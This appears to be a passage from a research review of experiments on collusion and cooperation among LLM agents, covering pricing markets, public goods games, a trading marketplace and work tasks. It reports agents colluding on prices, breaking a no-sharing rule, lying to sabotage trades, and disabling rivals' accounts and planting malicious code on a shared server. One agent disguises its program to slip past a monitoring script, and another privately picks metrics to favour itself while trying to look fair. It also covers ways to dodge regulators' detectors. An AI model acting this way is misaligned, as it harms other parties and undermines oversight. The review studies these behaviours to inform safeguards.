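| Regime | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price, of 7 |
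|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 | 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | 6 |
| Hidden penalty on profit | 0.08 | 3 |

The hidden penalty grew with the amount and duration of overpricing. The firms saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they knew about the regulator. This suggests that financial penalties can work without reminders. But the warning alone also seemed to help, unlike the ban in the Cournot market. Seven runs with one model are too few to measure either effect precisely. Under a second prompt, which pointed out that lower prices usually sell more, average prices were already slightly below the competitive level without any intervention.

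Fines have to be large enough to deter collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a similar pricing experiment in which the firms ran on a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and a language model acted as a "warden" that set the fines. With fines, the firms' profits fell only from 44% to 39% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels, a difference well within the margin of error. The fines generally took a few percent of profit, whereas moving from competition to full collusion would have raised profit by about half.

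In the same experiment, an instruction to avoid collusion made buyers worse off by raising the average price from $1.67 to $1.90. The firms also earned less profit, because they often charged more than a monopolist would. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions, so the small model's failure may come more from poor reasoning than from a tendency to collude.

The Cournot comparison also favoured enforcement because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues screened several versions of their enforcement system in pilot runs and chose one that reduced severe market division. They describe no similar search for a better-worded ban. The final results come from new runs, so the improvement under enforcement is not just a lucky pilot result. However, a clearer ban might have done better than the one they tested.

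### Whether the firms were colluding

The collusion level depends on who produces each good, not on the price buyers pay, so the two can move differently. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention that firms in the original experiment often settled near 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. The table compares that outcome with three others, assuming both firms behave the same way.

| Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer goods | Price | Profit per firm | Collusion level |
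|---|---|---|---|
| Competition: 46.7 and 26.7 | $63.30 | $1,444 | 0 |
| Full division: 60 and 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| Division with overproduction: 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| Equal percentage cut in both goods: 38.2 and 21.8 | $70.00 | $1,582 | 0 |

On this measure, firms making 80 and 5 units count as severe colluders, even though buyers pay less than under competition and the firms gain nothing. Firms that charge the monopoly price by cutting both outputs by the same percentage show no evidence of collusion.

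The penalised GPT-5 Mini firm seems to have been in the first position. By round 25 it had paid $3,028.20 in fines, the latest of which was $1,442. Fines of 35%, 75% and 100% on a profit of $1,442 add up to exactly $3,028.20, so the firm almost certainly earned that profit in each of the three rounds for which it was fined. With the latest fine, the Controller took the firm's entire profit for a round, even though that profit was slightly below the $1,444 it would have earned under competition.

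Average profits raise the same doubt. Without rules, the two firms together earned $79,829 per run, as much as they would have earned in 27.6 rounds of competition. The round-25 notice implies that runs lasted at least 25 rounds. If they lasted exactly 25, the firms earned about 11% more than under competition, less than half of the 25% that full division would have added. If they lasted 28 or more, the firms earned less than they would have by competing.

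Under enforcement, joint profits fell to $66,815, which is what competition would yield in 23.1 rounds. This contradicts the remark in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* that profits in the Cournot experiment stayed above the competitive level even under enforcement. The drop in profits is weak evidence that buyers benefited, since firms can lose profit through fines, suspensions or poor production decisions as well as through lower prices. Reporting consumer surplus, as Lin and colleagues did, would show whether buyers were better off.

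Even high profits would not prove that the firms were deterring each other from cutting prices. Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that collusion requires a response that makes cheating unprofitable. To test for such a response, they copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's behaviour with that in the original. Both versions used the same random draws, so the forced cut was, as far as possible, the only difference.

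Only one of nine prompted pricing agents punished the price cut. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so written plans are poor evidence of how an agent would respond to cheating. Lin and colleagues inferred that agents feared retaliation, partly because they were reluctant to re-enter markets they had left. Researchers could test this by forcing one firm to re-enter and produce 20 units of its rival's good, then checking whether the rival retaliates.

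The choice of remedy depends on why the firms specialise. If rivals punish cheating, a regulator has to make the arrangement unprofitable, but if each firm specialises out of habit, it may be enough to show it that making both goods would pay. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues show that their system reduced specialisation, but their results are much weaker evidence that it broke up a cartel.

### Remedies from human markets

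*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* considers how regulators' methods against human cartels might apply to AI agents. Besides fines, it proposes three degrees of exclusion: restricting an agent to less valuable transactions, removing it temporarily, and banning it permanently. The suspensions in the Cournot system correspond to temporary removal.

Leniency programmes instead give cartel members a reason to report one another. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A platform for agents could likewise give immunity to the first agent that reports a scheme. This assumes that the agent knows there is a scheme, but two firms that drifted into making different goods may have no agreement to report.

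Regulators can also change the market. In France, three mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth entered in 2012, and then launched cheap brands of their own. Garra tested a similar remedy by adding a third seller that set random prices around the original competitive level. The average price charged by the two language-model firms fell from 1.73 to 1.33, slightly below the competitive benchmark for the new market. Prices fell more than they did with either the warning or the hidden penalty, but a third seller also takes customers from the other two, so the fall does not show how much collusion there had been.

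Collusion is harder to detect and attribute among agents than among human firms. Agents trained on similar data may make the same choice without coordinating, so the Oracle's check for simultaneous changes could flag two firms that had reacted the same way to the same price. However, similar training does not seem to explain the specialisation in the Cournot market, because mixed pairs specialised about as much as pairs of the same model. The difference in production costs between the two firms, which all the pairs shared, is a more likely influence.

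Even when an outcome looks collusive, it may be unclear which agent caused it, or whether the agent's developer or the company using it should be held responsible. When the GPT-5 Mini firm faced a penalty of 100%, its only competitor had a clean record. Collusion requires at least two firms, although one firm can specialise on its own.

Sanctions also depend on each agent keeping a stable identity. The simulated firms could not escape their records, but the owner of a real agent could replace it with a slightly modified copy and claim that it was new. Owners could evade even permanent exclusion this way, unless the platform tied the record to the owner.

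The Cournot researchers could calculate competitive output exactly because they had chosen the costs and the demand. Real regulators rarely have such a benchmark, and agents may learn to satisfy whatever measure replaces it. In this market, both firms could cut output by the same proportion, which would raise the price to $70 but leave their market shares at competitive levels. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might exploit fixed thresholds. A detector that tracked total output as well as market shares would catch this strategy, if the regulator knew how much competitive firms would produce.

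## Cooperation games and a marketplace: punishment, reputation, contracts and mediators

The experiment with two firms compared one system of enforcement with one written ban. Small games let researchers compare many more arrangements, because every choice has a known payoff and most games last only a few rounds. The harms are also simple, such as free-riding on others' contributions or accepting goods and delivering nothing in return.

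### Why free-riding pays

Seyedin and colleagues held their elections within a public goods game, in which the software multiplies players' contributions to a common pool and divides the result equally among all players. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven agents play for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens per agent per round and a multiplier of 1.6.

Suppose all seven share one pool. If everyone contributes everything, the 140 tokens grow to 224 and each agent receives 32. If one agent keeps its 20 tokens, the other 120 grow to 192 and each agent receives 27.4, so the free-rider ends with 47.4. Each token contributed returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, tokens to its contributor, so an agent ends with more by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do. If all seven keep their tokens, each ends with 20 instead of 32.

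Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between two groups at the start of each round. Members of one group could only contribute, while members of the other could also spend tokens from a separate allowance of 20 to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. If all six other agents spent one token each on punishing the free-rider, it would lose 18, more than the 15.4 it had gained. But as in the fishery of Gupta and colleagues, each punisher would do better by leaving the punishment to the others.

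### Choosing a group that can punish

The table compares four conventional models with reasoning models. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini (high) come from a single run each, and the others from five.

| Model | Average contribution, of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
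| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The conventional models reached high contributions and sustained them. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions fell to zero, o1-preview and o3-mini (high) swung between cooperation and free-riding, and the other two versions of o3-mini gave about 10 tokens each round.

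Both o1 models often avoided the group with sanctions and often free-rode, but models that chose that group more often did not always contribute more. o3-mini (medium) always chose it but contributed only 11 tokens, while GPT-4o-mini chose it much less often and contributed 15. A model's general tendency to cooperate may explain both its choice of group and its contributions. Assigning agents to groups at random would show how much the power to punish adds to contributions.

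The cooperative groups hardly used their power to punish. In the human experiment on which the game is based, participants punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o almost never punished. Agents running on o3-mini (high), which punished heavily, earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had, including the allowance, if nobody had contributed or punished. Their contributions alone should have brought them about 47.5 tokens, so punishment cost each agent roughly ten tokens a round.

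The divide between reasoning and conventional models no longer holds among newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, each played once. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always made the selfish choice, and Gemini did so with reasoning switched on or off. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games but free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

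GPT-4o never free-rode in the earlier experiment, so the design of the game matters as well as the model. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points in a game with no later rounds, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal. The newer models' selfish choices may therefore show mainly that they are good at following an instruction to be selfish.

### Whether punishment pays for itself

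A fine helps a group only if it raises contributions enough to make up for the wealth it destroys. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, studied groups of five in which one agent, the leader, could fine the others. In one version, the software multiplied the shared pool by 2.5, so each point contributed added 1.5 points to the group's total wealth. A 3-point fine therefore had to raise contributions by at least 2 points to make up for the loss. Leaders running on Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this badly, and their fines destroyed part of the wealth gained through cooperation.

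Other recent experiments give conflicting results on whether punishment raises contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that adding a punishment stage to a public goods game did not raise contributions, whatever the size of the model. This secondary result needs replication, partly because a program had to extract the size of each punishment from free text. In a similar task in *Bias Cascade* (2026), agents punished low contributors early, and the group then kept up higher contributions without further punishment.

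*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) showed how much the effect can depend on the model. In its donor game, 12 agents met in changing pairs. One agent in each pair, the donor, decided how much of its wealth to give up, and the other received double that amount. No pair met twice, so giving could benefit a donor only if later partners learned of it and responded. Each donor saw a short record of what its recipient, and that recipient's earlier partners, had given. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The process ran for ten generations.

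In a second version, donors could also pay to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's wealth. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer than without this option, populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash became much poorer, and the wealth of GPT-4o populations changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, which explains their losses. Claude agents punished in only 0.06%, a handful of times in total, so the punishments themselves can hardly explain their gain. The threat of punishment may have encouraged generosity, or the gain may be partly chance, because Claude's five runs differed widely.

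The threat of punishment can change a single decision. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 profiles of imaginary people and had a model choose for each one between two lawful actions and a crime, in scenarios involving shoplifting, an assault in a bar and the sex trade. They varied the punishment each person expected on a scale from 0 to 5. With Qwen2.5-72B, crime rose sharply when the text indicated that offenders rarely got into trouble. At level 3, "serious consequences likely", crime fell to zero in all three scenarios.

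Nobody in these scenarios was punished, so the result measures one model's response to a sentence about risk. The 10,000 profiles are also not independent, because the same model made the decision for each of them. The rate of offending depends on the model too. When the text did not mention punishment, Llama-3.3-70B chose the assault for 12% of the people in one country, compared with 0.25% for Qwen. Each agent also decided only once, so it could not learn whether the threat was real. In CoordX World, where agents acted repeatedly, Anchor kept offending after dozens of sanctions.

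Agents that write their own rules seem to prefer leaving punishment to an authority. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents debated rules for three environments in 30 runs and never proposed that members pay to punish one another. They always left penalties to the software or an overseer. A rule for punishment among members did appear when the rules evolved instead of being debated.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

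CoopEval compares mechanisms that do not require agents to pay for punishment. The prisoner's dilemma, one of its four games, shows how they work. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player one point more, whatever the other does. The mechanisms change this as follows:

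- **Repetition:** The same two players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Defecting gains 1 point now, but if the partner responds by defecting from then on, it costs 1 point in each later round, and a player can expect four of those.
- **Reputation:** Partners change every round, but each player sees what its current partner did in the last three. A defector risks losing the cooperation of partners it has not yet met.
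- **Mediation:** A player may delegate its move to a program that follows a published plan. Suppose the program cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, a player gets 2 points by also delegating and at most 1 by refusing.
- **Contracts:** The software enforces payments that the players have agreed. If each cooperator collects 2 points from the other player, a lone defector keeps only 1 of its 3 points. Cooperating now earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.

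Before playing with a mediator or contract, each agent proposed a design and the group voted on which one to use. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can make full cooperation stable among self-interested players. In the repeated games, this holds if players are likely enough to meet again and, under reputation, have enough information about one another. Universal defection can also remain stable, so the proof does not establish what a given group will do.

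The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. A score of 0% means they earned no more than if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated. The scores measure payoffs, not the share of cooperative moves. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

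| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

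Contracts had their clearest advantage in the three-player public goods game. When the game is repeated, an agent can respond to a free-rider only by contributing less itself, which also hurts the third player. A contract can penalise only the free-rider. Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even when the chosen plan made delegating worthwhile.

Reputation did worst, although agents had the information they needed to reward good partners. They defected at least 80% of the time against a partner that had just defected, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Early defections therefore spread distrust, and later cooperation did little to repair it. Cooperation fell further when agents could see the records of their partners' earlier partners, although this should have helped them tell an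 unprovoked defection from a justified one.

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned most. They reused the recorded payoffs and gave successful models a growing share of the population, but the models themselves did not learn. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 7% to 2% because the more cooperative models lost users. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to 99% or 100%. These results suggest that competition need not erode cooperation when the rules make cooperation profitable.

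Enforceable contracts can also harm some of the agents that accept them. In the public goods game, Claude earned an average of 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had free-ridden, although its results varied widely between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". They also warn that the mechanisms could help agents collude against outsiders. For example, an enforceable contract could have made it easier for the two firms in the Cournot market to divide the products between them.

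### A marketplace with cheats

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tried several of these arrangements in a longer and less abstract setting. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 traded for 200 rounds. Each agent could make one of three goods. Making an item lowered its utility by 1 unit, and consuming an item of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. An agent that made two items and exchanged them for two it needed therefore gained 6 − 2 = 4 units. But an agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen instructed the agents to care only about their own utility.

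In every version, agents could send private messages to their neighbours and public ones to everyone. The researchers also added programs that always cheated: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, bringing the total to 16 of 34 traders. The table gives the original agents' average total utility over the rounds.

| Arrangement | How it worked | Rounds 1–50, no cheating programs | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheating programs | All 200 rounds |
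|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carried out the exchange if both sides delegated | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents could drop neighbours and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | Warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No formal mechanism | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Breaking a signed deal cost 6 units | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
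| Reputation | Public score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | Complaints checked against a public ledger | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | Spending 1 unit took 3 from another agent | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The regulator was adapted from the system that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used in the Cournot market. It did slightly better than messages alone and produced the most equal distribution of utility.

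The mediator probably did best because it removed the risk from a trade before either side could lose anything. When both traders delegated, the software exchanged the goods at the agreed terms, so neither could cheat. This is a form of blocking that agents choose for each trade. It charged no fee and took one extra command, and an honest trader gave up nothing by using it. Agents delegated 58% of trades. No one cheated in the rest, which Ng and Shen attribute to the mediator being available.

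The court acted only after a victim lost goods and filed a complaint. Filing cost 1 unit. A guilty trader paid 5 units and the victim received 3, while a false complaint brought a fine of 2. Ng and Shen conclude that the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged complaints. But a victim with a valid complaint would have gained 2 units after the fee, so an agent that cared only about utility should have filed it. The agents may have misjudged the odds, much as victims in CoordX World often failed to report crimes.

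Their explanation for why paid punishment failed, that agents left the punishing to others, is also incomplete. If everybody had done so, the market should have performed about as well as the one with messages only, but it produced 41% less utility in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived. The agents must have spent utility on punishing one another, traded less, or both. The market with a court had a similar early deficit, so the court going unused cannot fully explain that result either.

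Contracts worked much better in CoopEval than in this market. In CoopEval, the group voted on one contract for a simple game, whereas agents in the market had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal. Of 4,817 contracts, 3,330 reached the point of delivery, and traders broke 21% of those. The market with contracts completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with messages only. The market with a mediator completed 8,330, also fewer than with messages only, so its advantage came from more valuable trades.

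Each arrangement had only one run, so some of the gaps may be chance. Ng and Shen later replaced the simple cheating programs with saboteurs that could write messages, and the first version raised the honest agents' utility by 14%, about as large as the mediator's lead over the market where agents chose their partners. The mediator's lead over the court and paid punishment is much larger and less likely to be chance. The mediator may also have benefited from its prompt, which called delegation "your strongest tool against defection".

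The most damaging saboteurs relied on lies that nobody could check. They cited a real trade and then invented a motive, for instance that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the first 50 rounds after the saboteurs arrived, and total utility fell by 13.3%. The mediator's ability to guarantee delivery did not help agents whom the saboteurs had talked out of trading.

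### What the games leave out

Players in these games choose from a short list of moves, and the designers know in advance which move counts as cheating. A mediator can guarantee an exchange of goods because the software can check both deliveries, but honest advice or careful work would be much harder to guarantee. The experiments are also too short to show late changes in behaviour, such as the lying in Emergence World's Claude town. CoopEval's repeated games lasted 15 rounds, and each crime in Law in Silico took one decision.

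Results from simple games can also depend on how the game is presented. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models on several classic games with small changes in presentation. Reversing the order in which the instructions listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, although the rules and payoffs stayed the same. Differences of that size between institutions may therefore come partly from how the prompts describe them.

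Most of the games also assume that whoever enforces the rules is honest. The software always carries out the mediator's plan and collects the payments due under a contract. When the host cheated in CoordX World, central enforcement protected the offenders and punished innocent agents.

Baltaji and Varshney studied a less scripted kind of dishonesty by letting players offer payments to the leader who set the fines. These payments only moved points between players, so any harm to the group came from weaker enforcement and lower contributions. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna imposed smaller fines on free-riders who offered a bribe, even when the leaders were instructed to put the group's earnings first. Players running on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered bribes.

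Publishing the contributions, offers and fines did not reliably help. In groups with an added player that always free-rode and offered the leader a minimal bribe, publishing them significantly reduced the group's earnings. The other players could see the free-riding and the bribes but could not replace the leader, and they may have concluded that contributing was pointless.

A second part of Law in Silico suggests how agents respond when a court is corrupt. In a simulation run by DeepSeek-Chat, three workers faced a company that tried to cut their pay and spend less on safety. In the corrupt version, the software overturned rulings and new laws that favoured the workers 70% of the time. The workers filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits per run, compared with 7 without the corruption, and turned to protest and sabotage. The company's own lawsuits rose from 0.8 to 4.3. There were only six runs of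 each version, but they illustrate how the stronger party can use a corrupt court against the weaker one, which a game with guaranteed fair enforcement cannot show.

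## Agents doing real work: written rules and self-made arrangements

Agents at work have a job to finish, such as checking code or looking up figures, and other agents matter mainly as help or obstacles. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses several incidents in 2026 in which groups of agents went beyond their authorised tasks. Researchers can't rerun such incidents under different rules, so they have built small, repeatable versions of similar situations.

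### A quiz that copies must take alone

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave several copies of one model the same four-question quiz. Each question asked what share of workers in a US state had construction jobs. The researchers generated the answers at random, so no copy could know them from training. Each copy's private notes contained two of the four answers. In every round, half the copies had the answer and the other half needed it.

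The copies could communicate only through a public wiki with no search function or list of pages. In each round, a copy could write on one page and then read one page before it had to answer. It could read a page only by typing the exact title, so it found a missing answer only if it chose the same title as a copy that had posted it. Economists use the term "Schelling point" for a meeting place that people choose without communicating.

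The prompt described the quiz as "an individual evaluation" and prohibited agents from sharing answers or using each other's. This rule carried no penalty, like the ban on collusion that failed in the two-firm market. Tan and colleagues counted one chance to collude each time a copy lacked the answer in a round. They counted it as collusion if the copy answered correctly after reading the answer on a page where another copy had written it. The table shows the percentage of chances in which copies colluded when only two were playing.

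| Copies of | Nothing banned | Only using answers banned | Only sharing answers banned | Both banned (full rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.2% | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not tested | 35.2% | 27.5% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Not tested | 34.0% | 32.5% | 33.5% |

The ban on sharing was enough to stop Claude Opus 4.6 from colluding, because its copies posted no answers for others to use. The ban on using answers also had some effect. Under that ban alone, copies posted 57% of the answers they held, compared with 100% without a rule. If they had found and used posted answers as often as they did without a rule, they would have colluded at about 14% of opportunities instead of 5.2%. Removing the rule also removed the description of the quiz as an individual evaluation, which may explain part of the difference.

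The full rule's wording changed which titles Qwen3-8B's copies chose, so they found each other's pages less often. This, rather than obedience, seems to explain the model's lower rate under the full rule, because its copies posted answers, and used the ones they found, about equally often under every version. Gemma 3 27B responded to neither half of the rule.

### Larger groups

With 16 copies, the rule lowered collusion in eight of fourteen models. It cut the rate from 55.2% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 43.4% to 6.9% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Four models showed no clear change, and two colluded more with the rule. Gemma's rate rose from 61.8% to 73.2%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the ban may have given its copies the idea of sharing, but they did not test this.

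Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever colluded, with or without the rule. But both models rarely used the wiki, so this is not clear evidence of honesty. When its notes did not contain an answer, Haiku 5.5 left the answer blank 97% of the time.

Across five open models tested at every group size, all under the full rule, the average collusion rate rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128. Much of this increase needs no change in any copy's behaviour. Suppose each copy that holds an answer has probability c of posting it under the title where a given reader looks. If h copies hold the answer and choose independently, the reader finds it with probability

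1 − (1 − c)^h.

If c is 10%, the reader finds the answer 10% of the time when one copy holds it and 57% of the time when eight do. A rule that pairs of copies occasionally break can therefore fail much more often in a large group. Tan and colleagues used the behaviour of pairs to predict the collusion rates of groups of up to 16 copies, and their predictions were accurate to within about two percentage points.

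In groups of 64 and 128, some copies also responded to what others had written. Gemma's copies posted more often after reading pages that already had many notes. To test whether the notes were the cause, the researchers showed pairs of Gemma copies a page from a 64-copy game, and the posting rate rose from 20% to 63%. Seeing that others had broken the rule seems to have made Gemma's copies more likely to break it.

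Mixing models reduced collusion without relying on agents to obey a rule. Two Gemma copies chose the same title 64% of the time and two Qwen3-8B copies 30% of the time, but a Gemma copy paired with a Qwen3-8B copy did so only about 5% of the time. This protection depends on agents having no list of the wiki's pages, because agents that could browse the wiki would not need to guess the same title. The largest groups contained only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they provide no evidence about large groups of the strongest models.

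### When nothing labels an act as wrong

Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed a rule that named the forbidden act, but an agent may not recognise collusion that its prompt describes in neutral terms. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested this with two games instead of a work task. An agent could accept or refuse a private channel, or a private source of strategic hints, to share with one partner against the other players.

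Ten of twelve models accepted the tool at least 98% of the time, even when the offer described it as secret and unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every such offer. When the description still presented the tool as private and exclusive but did not call it unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Its refusals are hard to interpret as a judgement about fairness, because it also refused fair tools open to every player.

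By contrast, when the offer raised explicit ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0% and 16%. Three smaller models still accepted more than half the time. Zeng and Rudzicz point out that someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to include such a warning.

### Three agents and one server

Agents can also harm one another without any plan to cheat, because their instructions conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in actual use. Three copies of a Claude model had instructions to rewrite the same Python program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

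Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code that appeared to come from another agent. One agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

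Anthropic sorted the endings into four types: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the conflict remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, the newest model in the comparison, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a win by force or remained unsettled.

Agents sometimes behaved badly before reaching a truce. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force more quickly.

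The older models' lack of restraint on the shared server is surprising, because Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the quiz's ban on sharing answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes in Emergence World. One possible reason is that the quiz explicitly banned sharing answers, while Anthropic describes no rule against interfering with other agents on the server. Each agent was, however, clearly told to finish its migration, which it could not do while the others kept replacing its work.

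Rerunning the episodes with a written ban on sabotage would test this explanation. The designers could also have blocked the most damaging acts by withholding administrator rights on the server, which allowed at least some agents to revoke other agents' access. The agents could still have overwritten one another's code.

### A tournament with chosen metrics

In several episodes, agents running on Mythos 5 created their own institution. They agreed to measure how well the program performed in each language and to let the winner keep the program. The losing agents accepted the result and stopped working on their versions, although nothing in the software forced them to.

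In the example Anthropic describes, the agent assigned to Rust looked for tournament criteria that would seem fair to the other agents but would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents then conceded to the Rust agent. Anthropic does not report how many episodes included a tournament or how often the agent that proposed the criteria won.

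Even if the criteria had been fair, the decision would not have been the agents' to make. The instructions specified a particular language, not the fastest one, so the losing agents gave up their assigned tasks to keep their agreement with the others. The tournament was still better than hours of sabotage, which could have left the server unusable. In many other successful episodes, agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which returned the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

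Anthropic also tried organising agents through prompts. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. One prompt instructed them to form teams, another specified the teams, and a third put one agent in charge as chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were poor.

The model mattered more. Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed many changes to the shared code but rarely got them accepted, partly because the changes conflicted. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by each keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 did substantial work on shared files and also got a high proportion of their changes accepted.

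### Shared queues and matching prices

Agents at work can overuse shared resources just as simulated fishers do. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic proposes a forum where agents could agree on common practices, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and willingness to cooperate. A limit on requests built into the software would restrain agents that ignored such an agreement.

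Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began coordinating almost immediately. In the first round, one warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

The experiment shows how readily agents instructed to seek profit agree on prices, but Anthropic mentions no instruction against collusion, so it did not test whether a rule could stop them. The evidence of collusion is weaker in the version without direct communication, where sellers could see one another's public listings and matched prices to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion, but sellers with identical costs would also match prices under fierce competition, at or just above 10. Telling collusion from competition requires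 knowing how far prices were above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

### Collusion after the reward stops

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether agents that break a rule for a reward will follow it again once the reward is removed. The experiment used pairs of agents that checked each other's work. Each agent first decided whether a Python function contained a bug. The two then exchanged evidence and accepted or rejected each other's work.

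The rule allowed an agent to accept only after seeing the complete log of its partner's actions. These logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent could send only two messages of up to 200 characters, so an agent could obey the rule only by rejecting everything. However, an agent earned 10 points when it judged its partner's work correctly and another 10 when its partner judged the agent's work correctly, so accepting usually earned more points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted.

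Each pair of agents played until they had colluded twice. Cahyono then saved their memories and resumed play under different conditions, using 15 saved histories for each of three models. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
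| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained 10-point fine | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward continues, with a fine and a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

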